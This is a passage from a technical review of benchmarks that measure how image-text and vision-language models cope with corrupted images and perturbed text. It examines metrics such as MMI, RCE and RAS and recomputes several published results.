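| ViT-L/14 (larger transformer) | LAION-2B | 72 | 42 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B, filtered for quality | 78 | 50 |

With the same training images, the convolutional encoder led by one point on corrupted images. Training on filtered images or using a larger network raised accuracy by six to ten points. Both also raised accuracy on the other test sets by six to eight points, so much of the gain on corrupted images may come from better recognition in general.

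### Five tasks with changes to images and text

Classification tests only how CLIP handles damaged images. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, tested twelve models on five tasks and altered the text as well:

| Task | What the model does | Test data | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text retrieval | Finds the caption for a picture, or the picture for a caption | Flickr30K, COCO | CLIP, ViLT, TCL, ALBEF, BLIP |
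| Visual reasoning | Decides whether a statement is true of a pair of pictures | NLVR2 | ALBEF, ViLT, BLIP, TCL, METER |
| Visual entailment | Decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither | SNLI-VE | ALBEF, TCL, METER |
| Captioning | Describes a picture | COCO | BLIP, GRIT, LLaVA, Mini-GPT4, BLIP2 |
| Text-to-image generation | Makes a picture from a caption | COCO | Stable Diffusion, GLIDE |

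The models date from 2021 to 2023, so the scores are historical, but later researchers can still use the design. Each of the four data collections has one version with altered images and one with altered text, for a total of eight datasets. Qiu and colleagues call all the alterations perturbations, whatever their strength.

There are 17 image perturbations: the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C, speckle noise, and "stylize", the same kind of repainting as in Stylized ImageNet. Each has five levels, for 85 settings in all. The 16 text perturbations have 60 settings:

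| Kind | Perturbations | Levels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption | None | | An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples. |
| Character | Hitting a neighbouring key, scanning errors, and inserting, replacing, swapping or deleting characters | 5 | An orange metal bowk strainer filled witj apples. |
| Word | Replacing a word with a synonym, inserting, swapping or deleting words, and inserting punctuation | 5 | An orange alloy bowl strainer filled with apples. |
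| Sentence | Rewriting in a formal, casual, passive or active style, and translating into German and back | 1 | Some apples are in an orange metal bowl strainer. |

A higher level of a character perturbation gives each character a greater chance of being altered. For most word perturbations, it changes more words.

### The MultiModal Impact score

The MultiModal Impact score (MMI) is the fall in a score as a share of the clean score. If $s_c$ is the score on clean data and $s_p$ the score on perturbed data,

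$$\mathrm{MMI}=\frac{s_c-s_p}{s_c}.$$

The retrieval score is the sum of six percentages, so its maximum is 600. They measure how often the right match is among the first 1, 5 and 10 results, both when searching for captions and when searching for images. Zero-shot CLIP scored 533.7 on the clean Flickr30K images and averaged 499.2 over the image perturbations, so its MMI was $(533.7-499.2)/533.7\approx 6.5\%$. Under zoom blur alone it scored 457.8, an MMI of 14.2%.

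MMI rises if the clean score improves and the perturbed score stays the same. Training CLIP further on the retrieval task raised its clean score to 544.3, while its average on perturbed images barely changed, at 499.3. Its MMI therefore rose from 6.5% to 8.3%, which counts as a loss of robustness even though the model did no worse on perturbed images. The further training did help with perturbed text, where the average rose from 492.3 to 512.0.

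MMI also depends on the choice of score. Qiu and colleagues graded BLIP's captions with several measures of similarity to captions written by people. For the same captions, BLIP's MMI is 11.9% under ROUGE-L and 26.0% under CIDEr. These figures use corrected averages that divide the sum of 17 scores by 17. The published averages for BLIP and GRIT are too low because they divide it by 18.

The error also changed how the captioners compare. These are the figures for ROUGE-L:

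| Captioning model | Published MMI (%) | MMI after dividing by 17 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 16.8 | 11.9 |
| GRIT | 14.2 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| BLIP2 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Mini-GPT4 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

In the published column, all three models built on large language models lose less than the two older ones. After the correction, GRIT loses less than LLaVA and BLIP2.

The formula gives the wrong sign for scores where lower is better, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Qiu and colleagues used to compare generated pictures with real ones. When Stable Diffusion made four pictures per caption, neighbouring-key errors raised its FID from 218.8 to 315.9. The formula gives −44%, which would mean an improvement. Qiu and colleagues report a 44% loss, so they must have reversed the sign.

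Even with the right sign, the percentage depends on how many pictures the model makes:

| Pictures per caption | FID, original captions | FID, neighbouring-key errors | Rise | Rise as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 218.8 | 315.9 | 97.1 | 44% |
| 8 | 171.0 | 270.8 | 99.8 | 58% |
| 16 | 130.9 | 239.3 | 108.4 | 83% |

The percentage nearly doubles, although FID rises only slightly more. MMI is therefore hard to interpret without the clean and perturbed scores.

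### Missing Object Rate

FID compares collections of pictures, so it does not show whether a picture contains what the caption asked for. The Missing Object Rate (MOR) checks this with GLIP, a model that finds objects named in text. For each generated picture, GLIP looks for the objects that COCO's labels list for the original photograph. If it finds $N_{GT}$ of them in pictures made from the original captions and $N_P$ in pictures made from perturbed ones,

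$$\mathrm{MOR}=\frac{N_P-N_{GT}}{N_{GT}}.$$

If GLIP finds 200 objects with the original captions and 175 with misspelt ones, the missing object rate (MOR) is −12.5%. Despite its name, the rate is negative when objects are missing.

The results depend on the confidence threshold used to count objects detected by GLIP. With four pictures per caption and a threshold of 0.7, MOR was −12.5% for neighbouring-key errors, −6.1% for deleted words and −2.1% for formal rewriting. At a threshold of 0.5, MOR was −5.3% for neighbouring-key errors and −4.6% for deleted words, and deleting words did more harm than four of the six character perturbations.

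MOR also misses errors in an object's properties. In one example, deleting a word led Stable Diffusion to draw a fire hydrant in the wrong colour. Because the hydrant is still present, the error doesn't affect MOR.

### Whether image changes do more harm than text changes

Qiu and colleagues conclude that image-text models are more sensitive to image perturbations than to text perturbations. Their averages for retrieval mostly agree, but they mix very different kinds of text perturbation. The table gives MMI on Flickr30K, with a separate column calculated from the six character perturbations:

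| Model | All image perturbations (%) | All text perturbations (%) | Character perturbations only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 6.5 | 7.8 | 15.9 |
| CLIP, further trained | 8.3 | 5.9 | 12.9 |
| TCL, zero-shot | 24.2 | 11.0 | 20.2 |
| TCL, further trained | 10.0 | 5.1 | 11.6 |
| ALBEF, further trained | 8.7 | 4.5 | 10.4 |

For four of the five models, character errors reduce performance more than the average image perturbation does. The average for text is low because it includes five mild sentence rewrites, which reduce zero-shot CLIP's performance by only about 1%, compared with about 5% for the word perturbations.

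On the other two tasks tested with both kinds of perturbation, perturbing the text often reduced performance more. On visual reasoning, TCL's MMI was 4.4% with perturbed images and 11.0% with perturbed text, ViLT's was 4.7% and 6.9%, and BLIP's was 7.3% in both cases. On visual entailment, TCL's was 4.7% with perturbed images and 8.6% with perturbed text. The general conclusion that image perturbations do more harm therefore does not hold for every task or model.

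Even if the results were consistent, the effects of image and text corruptions would be hard to compare, because five levels of blur and five levels of typing errors share no scale. If the benchmark's designers had halved the rate of typing errors, text would have seemed less important without any change in the models. The present figures show only how much performance drops at these particular settings. One solution would be to compare levels of blur and typing errors that lower human accuracy equally.

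Character errors were consistently the most harmful of the three kinds of text perturbation, though word perturbations might do more harm at stronger settings. In zero-shot CLIP's retrieval results, the least harmful character perturbation, scanning errors, lowered performance by 10.4%, while the most harmful word perturbation, replacing words with synonyms, lowered it by 6.9%.

### Whether perturbed text keeps its meaning

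A small edit to text, such as deleting "not" from a statement, can easily change the right answer, whereas a few noisy pixels rarely change what a photograph shows.

Qiu and colleagues guard against this by using a language model to score how similar each perturbed sentence is in meaning to the original. If the score is below a preset threshold, they perturb the sentence again, up to 100 times. If no attempt passes, they remove the sentence from the benchmark.

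The filter may pass a sentence whose meaning has changed, because sentences that share most of their words tend to get similar embeddings. One of the paper's examples of word insertion changes "an orange metal bowl strainer" to "an old orange metal bowl strainer", which adds a claim the photograph may not support. In retrieval, the changed caption still fits its picture better than most other captions do, but in visual entailment such a change could turn a supported sentence into an unsupported one.

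The filter may also reject sentences that people can still read, because it relies on a neural network that typing errors can confuse, as they confuse the models under test. It would then discard the errors that are hardest for language models and keep the easier ones. The images do not go through such a filter, so text perturbations would look less harmful relative to image perturbations.

Ten volunteers each judged 5,000 image-text pairs from the perturbed versions of COCO and accepted 99.0% as matching. Because the pairs came from COCO, this is good evidence that the perturbed pairs are valid for testing retrieval. It is weaker evidence for visual reasoning and entailment, where a sentence can loosely match a picture and still be false.

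### Zoom blur and glass blur

Qiu and colleagues report that zoom blur is the most harmful image perturbation, and that glass blur and brightness are the mildest. Zoom blur was the worst for both captioning models they examined most closely, cutting BLIP's CIDEr score from 133.3 to 45.9 and GRIT's from 144.0 to 56.1. In retrieval on Flickr30K, the worst perturbation varied by model. It was stylizing for both versions of CLIP, pixelation for both versions of TCL, and zoom blur for ALBEF.

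Glass blur lowered zero-shot CLIP's retrieval score on Flickr30K by only 0.7%, which is surprising because it is one of the harder corruptions for image classifiers. Qiu and colleagues also tested 14 classifiers on ImageNet pictures, and the published accuracies average 47% under glass blur, compared with 45% under zoom blur and 75% under changed brightness.

Picture size may explain the difference. At level 5, glass blur moves pixels by at most four pixels, whatever the picture's size. ImageNet-C's pictures are 224 pixels wide, while COCO's photographs are typically 640. If the program blurs a photograph at full size and the model then shrinks it to 224 pixels, a shift of four pixels becomes 1.4. Zoom blur blends in copies enlarged by up to a third, so the blur is proportional to the picture's size and shrinking does not weaken it. Researchers who apply ImageNet-C's settings to larger photographs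 should check how strong each corruption is at the size the model uses.

### What the results say about model design

The paper links robustness to two features of model design, but its figures support neither link well. Qiu and colleagues describe BLIP as the most robust model in retrieval and suggest that learning to generate text helped. BLIP had the lowest MMI with perturbed text, at 3.9% on Flickr30K, but with perturbed images its MMI was 9.2%, higher than zero-shot CLIP's 6.5%.

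They also attribute TCL's advantage over the closely related ALBEF to an extra training objective, which compares images with images and texts with texts. The advantage comes from the visual reasoning task, where ALBEF's accuracy fell from about 83% to an average of about 53% with perturbed images and 52% with perturbed text, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even a change in brightness caused this drop, and ALBEF showed nothing similar on any other task, so a fault in the test seems more likely than extreme sensitivity. On visual entailment, the two models lost about the same amount of accuracy with perturbed text, and in retrieval the further-trained TCL lost slightly more than ALBEF.

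### Scoring agreement instead of correctness

Computing MMI requires a correct answer or a reference caption for every test item. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by measuring self-consistency. Its benchmark, MMCBench, covers more than 100 models that convert between text, images and speech. It has 23 text, 29 image and 16 speech corruptions, each in a light and a heavy version.

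To test a text-to-image model, they corrupt a caption, generate a picture from it, and use a CLIP model to measure how well the picture fits the original caption. They multiply each similarity by 100 and add up the results for the 23 corruptions, so the maximum score is 2,300. To test a captioning model, they compare its caption for the corrupted picture with the original picture, and the maximum score is 2,900.

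Half of the tests use randomly chosen items, and the other half use items whose text changes most under corruption. For text-to-image models, Zhang and colleagues picked 1,000 such captions from 10 million, also favouring complex wording and attractive pictures. Models did not always do worse on these "hard" captions. Under heavy corruption, the best model, IF XL, scored 630 on them and 577 on random captions.

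The scores for captioning random pictures include these:

| Captioning model | Light corruption | Heavy corruption | Fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 886 | 841 | 5.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 844 | 738 | 12.6 |
| BLIP2 with OPT-2.7b | 840 | 791 | 5.8 |
| BLIP Large | 774 | 692 | 10.6 |
| ViT-GPT2 | 551 | 503 | 8.7 |
| MiniGPT v2 | 498 | 468 | 6.0 |

Even CogVLM scores far below 2,900, but CLIP's similarity between a picture and a good caption is usually well below 1, so the score does not mean that most of CogVLM's captions are wrong. The ranking averages the light and heavy scores, so it reflects general caption quality as well as resistance to corruption. Qwen-VL-Chat scores higher than BLIP2 under light corruption, but its score drops more than twice as much as BLIP2's under heavy corruption.

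Zhang and colleagues also directly compare a model's outputs for clean and corrupted inputs. They warn that this can mislead, since a model that always writes the same poor caption would look perfectly consistent. Comparing the output with the original input reduces this problem, because a poor caption will not fit the image well.

Both versions of the score can penalise reasonable behaviour. Zhang and colleagues attribute MiniGPT v2's low score to its tendency not to caption corrupted pictures at all. Declining to caption a picture too damaged to read may be more useful than a confident guess, but it counts as inconsistency.

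### Corrupting image and text together

Most of these tests corrupt either the image or the text, although people often send a poor photograph with a hastily typed question. *VLM-RobustBench*, from 2026, corrupts images and keeps the question and answer format fixed. Qiu and colleagues altered both at once only in adversarial tests on retrieval, where combined attacks could do more damage than attacks on the image or text alone.

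Testing ordinary image and text corruptions separately does not show their combined effect. ALBEF kept 91.3% of its retrieval score with perturbed images and 95.5% with perturbed text. If the two effects were independent, it would keep about 87% with both. The true figure could be lower if the model relies on a clear caption to match a blurred picture, or on a clear picture to make up for a misspelt word. It could be higher if the same difficult pairs fail in both tests.

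## Vision-language models that answer questions about corrupted images

A vision-language model can answer some questions without using the picture. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model that answers "yellow" when asked about a banana's colour will usually be right, however blurred the photograph is. If accuracy stays the same under blur, either the model still recognises the blurred objects or the questions can be answered without recognising them. Image classifiers do not have this problem, because the image is their only input.

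### The no-image baseline and visual gain

*VLM-RobustBench* includes an extra test in which the model gets the question but no image. Its accuracy in this test is the no-image baseline, $\mathrm{Acc}_\varnothing$. Visual gain (VG) is the accuracy that the clean image adds:

$$\mathrm{VG}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_\varnothing.$$

Relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of this gain that a corruption $c$ removes:

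$$\mathrm{RCE}_c=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_c}{\mathrm{VG}}\times100\%.$$

ImageNet-C has a measure with almost the same name, but that one divides by AlexNet's rise in error.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with clean images, 74% with foggy images and 50% with no image. Its visual gain is 30 points, and fog removes 6 of them, so the RCE is 20% (6/30). The MultiModal Impact score would be only 7.5% (6/80), because it divides the loss by the model's full accuracy, including the 50 points it gets without an image.

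At an RCE of 100%, the model does no better than it would without the image. RCE can exceed 100% because a misleading image can cause a model to miss a question it would have guessed correctly from the text alone.

The researchers tested models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench mostly asks about what a picture shows. MMMU-Pro has harder questions from 30 academic subjects, each with ten options. The table gives results for four models, with the average loss over all corruptions worked out from the published RCE:

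| Model | Questions | Clean (%) | No image (%) | Visual gain (points) | Average loss (points) | Average RCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | MMBench | 88.4 | 40.2 | 48.2 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | MMBench | 90.7 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | MMBench | 86.3 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | MMBench | 85.3 | 41.2 | 44.1 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | MMMU-Pro | 31.5 | 24.4 | 7.1 | −0.5 | −6.8 |
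| Qwen3-VL-30B | MMMU-Pro | 40.7 | 23.7 | 17.0 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | MMMU-Pro | 37.3 | 25.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | MMMU-Pro | 33.0 | 22.2 | 10.8 | 2.6 | 24.2 |

Gemma-3-12B loses nearly the same number of points on MMBench and MMMU-Pro, but that loss is about 6% of the points the images contribute on MMBench and about 24% on MMMU-Pro.

How much a loss in accuracy matters depends on the model's visual gain on that benchmark. Qwen3-VL-4B's worst loss on MMMU-Pro is 7.4 points, but its visual gain there is only 7.1 points, so its accuracy falls to 24.1%, slightly below the 24.4% it gets with no image. The same loss on MMBench would leave the model with about 85% of its visual gain.

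The model scored 24.4% on MMMU-Pro without images and 24.1% under the worst corruption, a difference of one question. The paper reports 532 questions, but no whole number of right answers out of 532 gives the clean score of 31.5%. All the published clean scores fit 324 questions, which would mean the model got 102 right with clean images, 79 without images and 78 under the worst corruption. The paper calls this corruption "truly adversarial" because its RCE exceeds 100%, but one question is not enough to show that it is worse than having no image.

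Qwen3-VL-4B's negative average has a similar weakness. The model scored higher on MMMU-Pro under 74% of the corruptions than it did with clean images, and the researchers conclude that it hardly relies on images. But an unlucky clean score could have the same effect, because every corruption is compared with that one score. Half a point is fewer than two questions out of 324, so if the model narrowly missed a few questions with the clean images, almost every corruption would seem to help.

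An RCE near 100% also does not prove that a model ignores the image. Suppose a model answers 25 of 100 questions correctly without images. With blurred images, it might recognise enough to answer 15 more correctly, but be misled on 15 that it had guessed correctly without them. Its score would still be 25, although the images affected at least 30 answers.

### The most damaging corruptions

*VLM-RobustBench* covers 11 open models from four families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It has 42 corruption types at three levels and seven others, such as turning the picture upside down, at one strength, for 133 settings in all. The main averages cover the nine models that answer at once with a single letter. These are the average losses on MMBench, in percentage points, for the three Qwen3-VL and three InternVL3.5 models among them:

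| Corruption type | Qwen, low | Qwen, mid | Qwen, high | InternVL, low | InternVL, mid | InternVL, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Solarizing | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
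| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Upsampling, which enlarges the picture, caused the largest loss for every model on MMBench, up to 33.9 points for Molmo2-8B. Elastic transformation caused losses of up to 28.8 points. Of the 58 cases in which a model lost more than 10 points on MMBench, 27 came from three settings: upsampling at the middle and high levels, and elastic transformation at the high level.

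The researchers conclude that VLMs understand content well but are fragile when a corruption disturbs the layout of the picture. The image encoders in most VLMs divide a picture into small square patches, and the researchers suggest that moving or resampling pixels may produce patches unlike those in training, though they did not test this explanation.

The upsampling result is weak evidence for this claim. The published settings give only an enlargement factor, which is 6 at the highest level. Smoothly enlarging an image sixfold and shrinking it again would change it very little, so a loss of about 30 points suggests that the program does something more. For example, it may keep only the middle of the enlarged image, which would leave one thirty-sixth of the scene. The models would then fail because most of the scene was missing.

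The models' apparent resistance to noise also depends on how strong the noise is. The strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark has a standard deviation of 10% of the pixel range, which is between the two mildest levels of ImageNet-C. Shot noise gets much stronger. If its highest setting means that a white pixel receives five photons on average, the typical error there is $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ photons, or 45% of the signal. At that setting, shot noise lowered InternVL's score by 12.4 points and Gemma-3-12B's by 12.9.

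### Whether higher severity means greater difficulty

The central claim in *VLM-RobustBench* is that severity is a poor guide to difficulty. Mild glass blur cost the nine models 8.1 points on MMBench on average, while darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness cost 1.6. (A separate table gives 4.0 points for the same darkening in the Qwen family. That must be an error, since only 3.1% of those models' answers changed from right to wrong.)

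This comparison is between two corruption types, and "low" glass blur and "high" darkening are not measured on a common scale. ImageNet-C's severity levels were never equated across types either. Strong darkening changes every pixel greatly but can preserve most of the information. For example, if pixel values of 200 and 100 become 20 and 10, multiplying by ten restores them. Glass blur moves pixels around and loses their original positions. The result shows that people's first impression of damage can be wrong, but it does not show that more of the same corruption is easier.

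Testing whether models lose more performance as corruption gets stronger requires comparing levels within one corruption type. The researchers counted a violation whenever a model lost more at the low level than at the middle one, or more at the middle than at the high. They found violations in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro.

Many of these violations are probably due to chance. If a corruption had no real effect, its losses at the three levels would fall in random order. Only one of the six possible orders of three unequal losses rises throughout, so such a corruption would produce a violation about five times in six. Corruptions with little or no effect were common. At the middle level, the loss was no more than one point in 48% of cases on MMBench and 61% on MMMU-Pro. JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points at all three levels, and a single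 question can change the order of losses that small.

Glass blur is a real exception. Average losses were smaller at the high level than at the low one in all four model families, falling from 10.7 to 5.5 points for Gemma-3-12B. Glass blur smooths the picture and swaps nearby pixels, but the listed parameters change only the amount of smoothing between levels. Stronger smoothing may partly repair the roughness that the swaps create. The levels would then be in the wrong order, as with elastic transformation in ImageNet-C. This is a fault in the scale and gives little reason to think that heavier corruption is generally easier for VLMs.

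Mild glass blur was unexpectedly harmful here, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that glass blur hardly affected CLIP's retrieval. The two studies used different programs, settings and tasks, so their results do not conflict.

The size of the samples limits what one can read from smaller differences. If a share $a$ of a model's answers changes from right to wrong and a share $b$ from wrong to right, its loss is $a-b$, with a standard error over $n$ questions of

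$$\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}.$$

Mild glass blur turned 10.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on MMBench from right to wrong and about 2.4% from wrong to right, a net loss of 8.2 points. With 869 questions, the standard error is 1.2 points and the 95% interval runs from about 5.9 to 10.5, so the blur clearly lowered accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, turning pictures upside down changed 8.3% of answers from right to wrong and 4.1% from wrong to right, averaged over the models. For a single model with these rates and 324 questions, the 95% interval for the net loss runs from 0.4 to 8.0 points, which is too wide for ranking models.

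Each model's worst loss is also probably an overestimate, because the largest of 133 losses measured on the same questions tends to be one that chance increased.

### Changes that alter the right answer

Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by an average of 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1. The researchers call both losses catastrophic because the changes to the pictures are trivial. Mirroring pictures lowered scores by 6.9 points, which they rate as a moderate loss.

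Some answers scored as errors may be correct for the altered picture. If a question asks whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate, mirroring the photograph reverses the answer, but the benchmark keeps the old one. Inverting the colours turns a red car cyan, so a model that answers "cyan" is marked wrong. On MMBench, the average loss was largest in the image style category, and a corruption can also change a picture's style.

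A fair test would update the answers that these changes make wrong, or leave out the affected questions. Otherwise, accuracy drops both when a model misreads the image and when it correctly describes the changed scene but is marked wrong. The accuracy of a model that ignored the image and relied only on the question's wording would not drop at all.

Colour matters less for the academic questions in MMMU-Pro than for the questions in MMBench. Removing all colour lowered scores by 0.4 points on MMMU-Pro and 3.2 points on MMBench. Colour inversion lowered MMMU-Pro scores by 1.4 points. Usama and colleagues (2025) tested VLMs on corruptions like those in ImageNet-C and also found that sensitivity differs between tasks.

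### Models that reason before answering

The two models outside the main averages are "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They lose much more accuracy on MMMU-Pro than the ordinary versions do:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Worst loss (points) | Accuracy under the worst corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, immediate answer | 31.5 | 7.4 | 24.1 |
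| Qwen3-VL-4B, thinking | 43.5 | 19.1 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, immediate answer | 35.2 | 9.0 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 50.0 | 23.1 | 26.9 |

The thinking models lose more than twice as much accuracy as the ordinary versions, but they are still slightly more accurate under upsampling, the worst corruption. They start with a larger lead on clean images, and upsampling removes nearly all of it.

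This is probably because reasoning helps only when the model can get the necessary facts from the picture. For example, a model can't calculate the current in a circuit diagram if it can't read the resistor values, however much it reasons. The published tables give no-image scores only for the ordinary versions (24.4% and 23.8%), so they don't show how much the thinking versions can work out from the text alone.

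Smaller corruptions also affected the thinking models more than the ordinary ones. Averaged over all 133 settings, the larger thinking model lost 3.8 points on MMMU-Pro, while its ordinary version lost about half a point. The ordinary models' low average losses on MMMU-Pro are therefore probably due more to their poor use of the images than to good vision.

### Changes in answer probabilities

A corruption can make a model less sure of an answer without changing the answer. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces BENCH-C to measure such changes in confidence. The benchmark applies 19 corruption types at five levels to the images in 849 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers tested 13 open VLMs on the resulting 80,655 image-question pairs.

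They chose the questions from 4,000 candidates by testing three small models. A question scored highly if the models gave different answers at different levels. Suppose a model answers A, A, A, B and B to a question with four options as blur increases. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the variation is

$$\frac43\,(1-0.6^2-0.4^2)=0.64.$$

A model that gives the same answer at every level scores zero, whether or not the answer is right. The researchers kept only the 1,750 questions on which all three models showed some variation. From these, they selected questions with high variation that differed from one another in subject and wording.

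This removes most questions that a model can answer from the text alone, since a change in the image changes the answer. It addresses the same problem as visual gain, but question by question. However, the results don't measure how often corruption causes errors on ordinary questions. Sui and colleagues state that BENCH-C is for diagnosing failures and does not estimate how common they are.

Their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) combines two quantities. The first, $\mathcal C$, is the mismatch between confidence and correctness. If $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the model's chosen option, $\mathcal C$ is $1-p_{\max}$ when the choice is right and $p_{\max}$ when it is wrong. The second, $\mathcal S$, is the entropy of the option probabilities divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 for complete certainty to 1 when all options are equally likely. Writing $\Delta$ for the corrupted value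 minus the clean one, and $[x]_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise,

$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta\mathcal C-[\Delta\mathcal C]_+[-\Delta\mathcal S]_+-[\Delta\mathcal S]_+[-\Delta\mathcal C]_+.$$

A negative score means that the probabilities have become less reliable. The second term adds a penalty if the mismatch grows while the model becomes more certain, and the third reduces the credit if the mismatch shrinks while the model becomes less certain. Take two sets of probabilities for four options, a confident one (0.9, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03) and a hesitant one (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1):

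| Clean image | Corrupted image | $\Delta\mathcal C$ | $\Delta\mathcal S$ | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | Right and hesitant | +0.40 | +0.53 | −0.40 |
| Right and hesitant | Wrong and confident | +0.40 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Wrong and confident | Wrong and hesitant | −0.40 | +0.53 | +0.19 |

Accuracy reflects only the second change. RAS reflects all three, but it does not always reward sensible confidence. A model whose confidence always matches its accuracy might be 90% confident and right 90% of the time on clean images, and 70% confident and right 70% of the time on blurred ones. Its average mismatch rises from $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$ to $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$, so its RAS is −0.24 or lower. For an equally accurate model that is always completely certain, the average mismatch rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and the RAS is −0.20. The second model scores better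 even though its confidence does not fall on blurred images, which are harder.

All 13 models lost accuracy on average, by between 4.0 and 11.5 points. Across all models and corruptions, the answers divided as follows:

| Clean answer | Corrupted answer | Share of cases (%) | Average RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9 | −0.019 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0 | −0.709 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8 | +0.462 |
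| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2 | −0.021 |

Corruption corrected two answers for every five it spoiled. The researchers emphasise silent damage, in which an answer stays right but loses support. When an answer stayed right, however, the probability of the chosen option fell by only about 0.02 on average. Multiplying each RAS by its share shows that roughly four-fifths of the overall decline came from answers that changed between right and wrong, which accuracy already counts.

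Ranking the models by RAS also gives an order similar to ranking them by loss of accuracy. Eight of the 13 have the same rank on both, and none moves more than two places. Qwen2.5-VL is last on both, but it was the most accurate model on clean images (66.7%) and on corrupted ones (55.2%). It is still a better choice for poor photographs than Falcon2, which lost the least accuracy but was right on only 40.0% of corrupted images.

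The study also found that the scores of initially wrong answers improved more as corruption grew stronger. Sui and colleagues read this as instability rather than real correction. Random changes in answers would also raise these scores, which supports their reading. An answer that is already wrong cannot get worse, so if heavy blur makes a model guess again, some guesses will be right. The same guessing makes some initially right answers wrong.

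Their abstract reports that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the probabilities less reliable. Every model lost accuracy on average, but these averages combine all types and levels of corruption, so they could hide gains from mild ones. Other evidence for real gains is slight. In *VLM-RobustBench*, a few mild changes such as faint noise raised accuracy on MMBench by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, or one or two questions in 869, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion from these gains.

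### GLM-5.3 with and without the image

The clearest use of a no-image baseline comes from a larger model. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) gave vision to GLM-5.3, a text-only language model, by connecting it to the image encoder of another model, Kimi K2.6. They trained only the small network connecting the two, which has about 50 million parameters.

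They tested the result on all 1,730 questions of MMMU-Pro. They first tried several levels of noise and brightness on 180 of the questions to find damaging ones, then confirmed the two worst on the other 1,550. This avoids the bias that comes from selecting the largest loss and measuring it on the same questions.

| Image | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Change from clean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
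| Clean | 1,730 | 62.9 | |
| None | 1,730 | 41.9 | −21.0 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 1,730 | 63.2 | +0.4 |
| Brightness × 1.5 | 1,730 | 62.2 | −0.7 |
| No colour | 1,730 | 63.8 | +0.9 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1.0 | 1,550 | 41.3 | −21.4 |
| Brightness × 12 | 1,550 | 45.2 | −17.5 |

In the control comparison, the image adds 21 points (95% interval 18.5 to 23.6), so the model cannot be answering everything from the text. Since its accuracy holds steady under moderate noise, it must still be getting the information it needs from the pictures. None of the nine moderate settings had a clear effect, and the largest change, a gain of 1.9 points, is within the variation Lee and colleagues expect between runs because the model chooses its words partly at random.

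The strongest noise, with a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white, lowered accuracy about as much as removing the image did, for an RCE of roughly 100%. Twelvefold brightening removed about 83% of the visual gain. The first trial on 180 questions roughly indicates the effect of the levels between. Noise of 0.25 lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and noise of 0.5 by 9.4. Threefold brightening had no visible effect, and sixfold brightening lowered accuracy by 11.7 points.

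"Moderate" is an accurate label for these settings, since the strongest moderate noise is no stronger than the strongest noise in *VLM-RobustBench*. The test also covers only noise, brightness and colour, with none of the blurs or distortions that did the most harm to the smaller VLMs. GLM-5.3 with an added image encoder may behave differently from a model that learned from pictures and text together.

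### Training a model to restore the picture

Some models can generate images as well as answer questions about them, so they might give better answers about a corrupted image if they first generate a cleaner version of it. In *CLEAR*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, Bagel, to do this.

The model doesn't produce a finished picture. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps, as image generators do, but works on a compressed list of numbers that represents the picture. It then uses this list, along with the original damaged image, to answer the question. Training had two stages:

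1. The model learned from 24,000 worked examples, half of which included the restoration step. It also learned to make its restored version resemble the clean picture.
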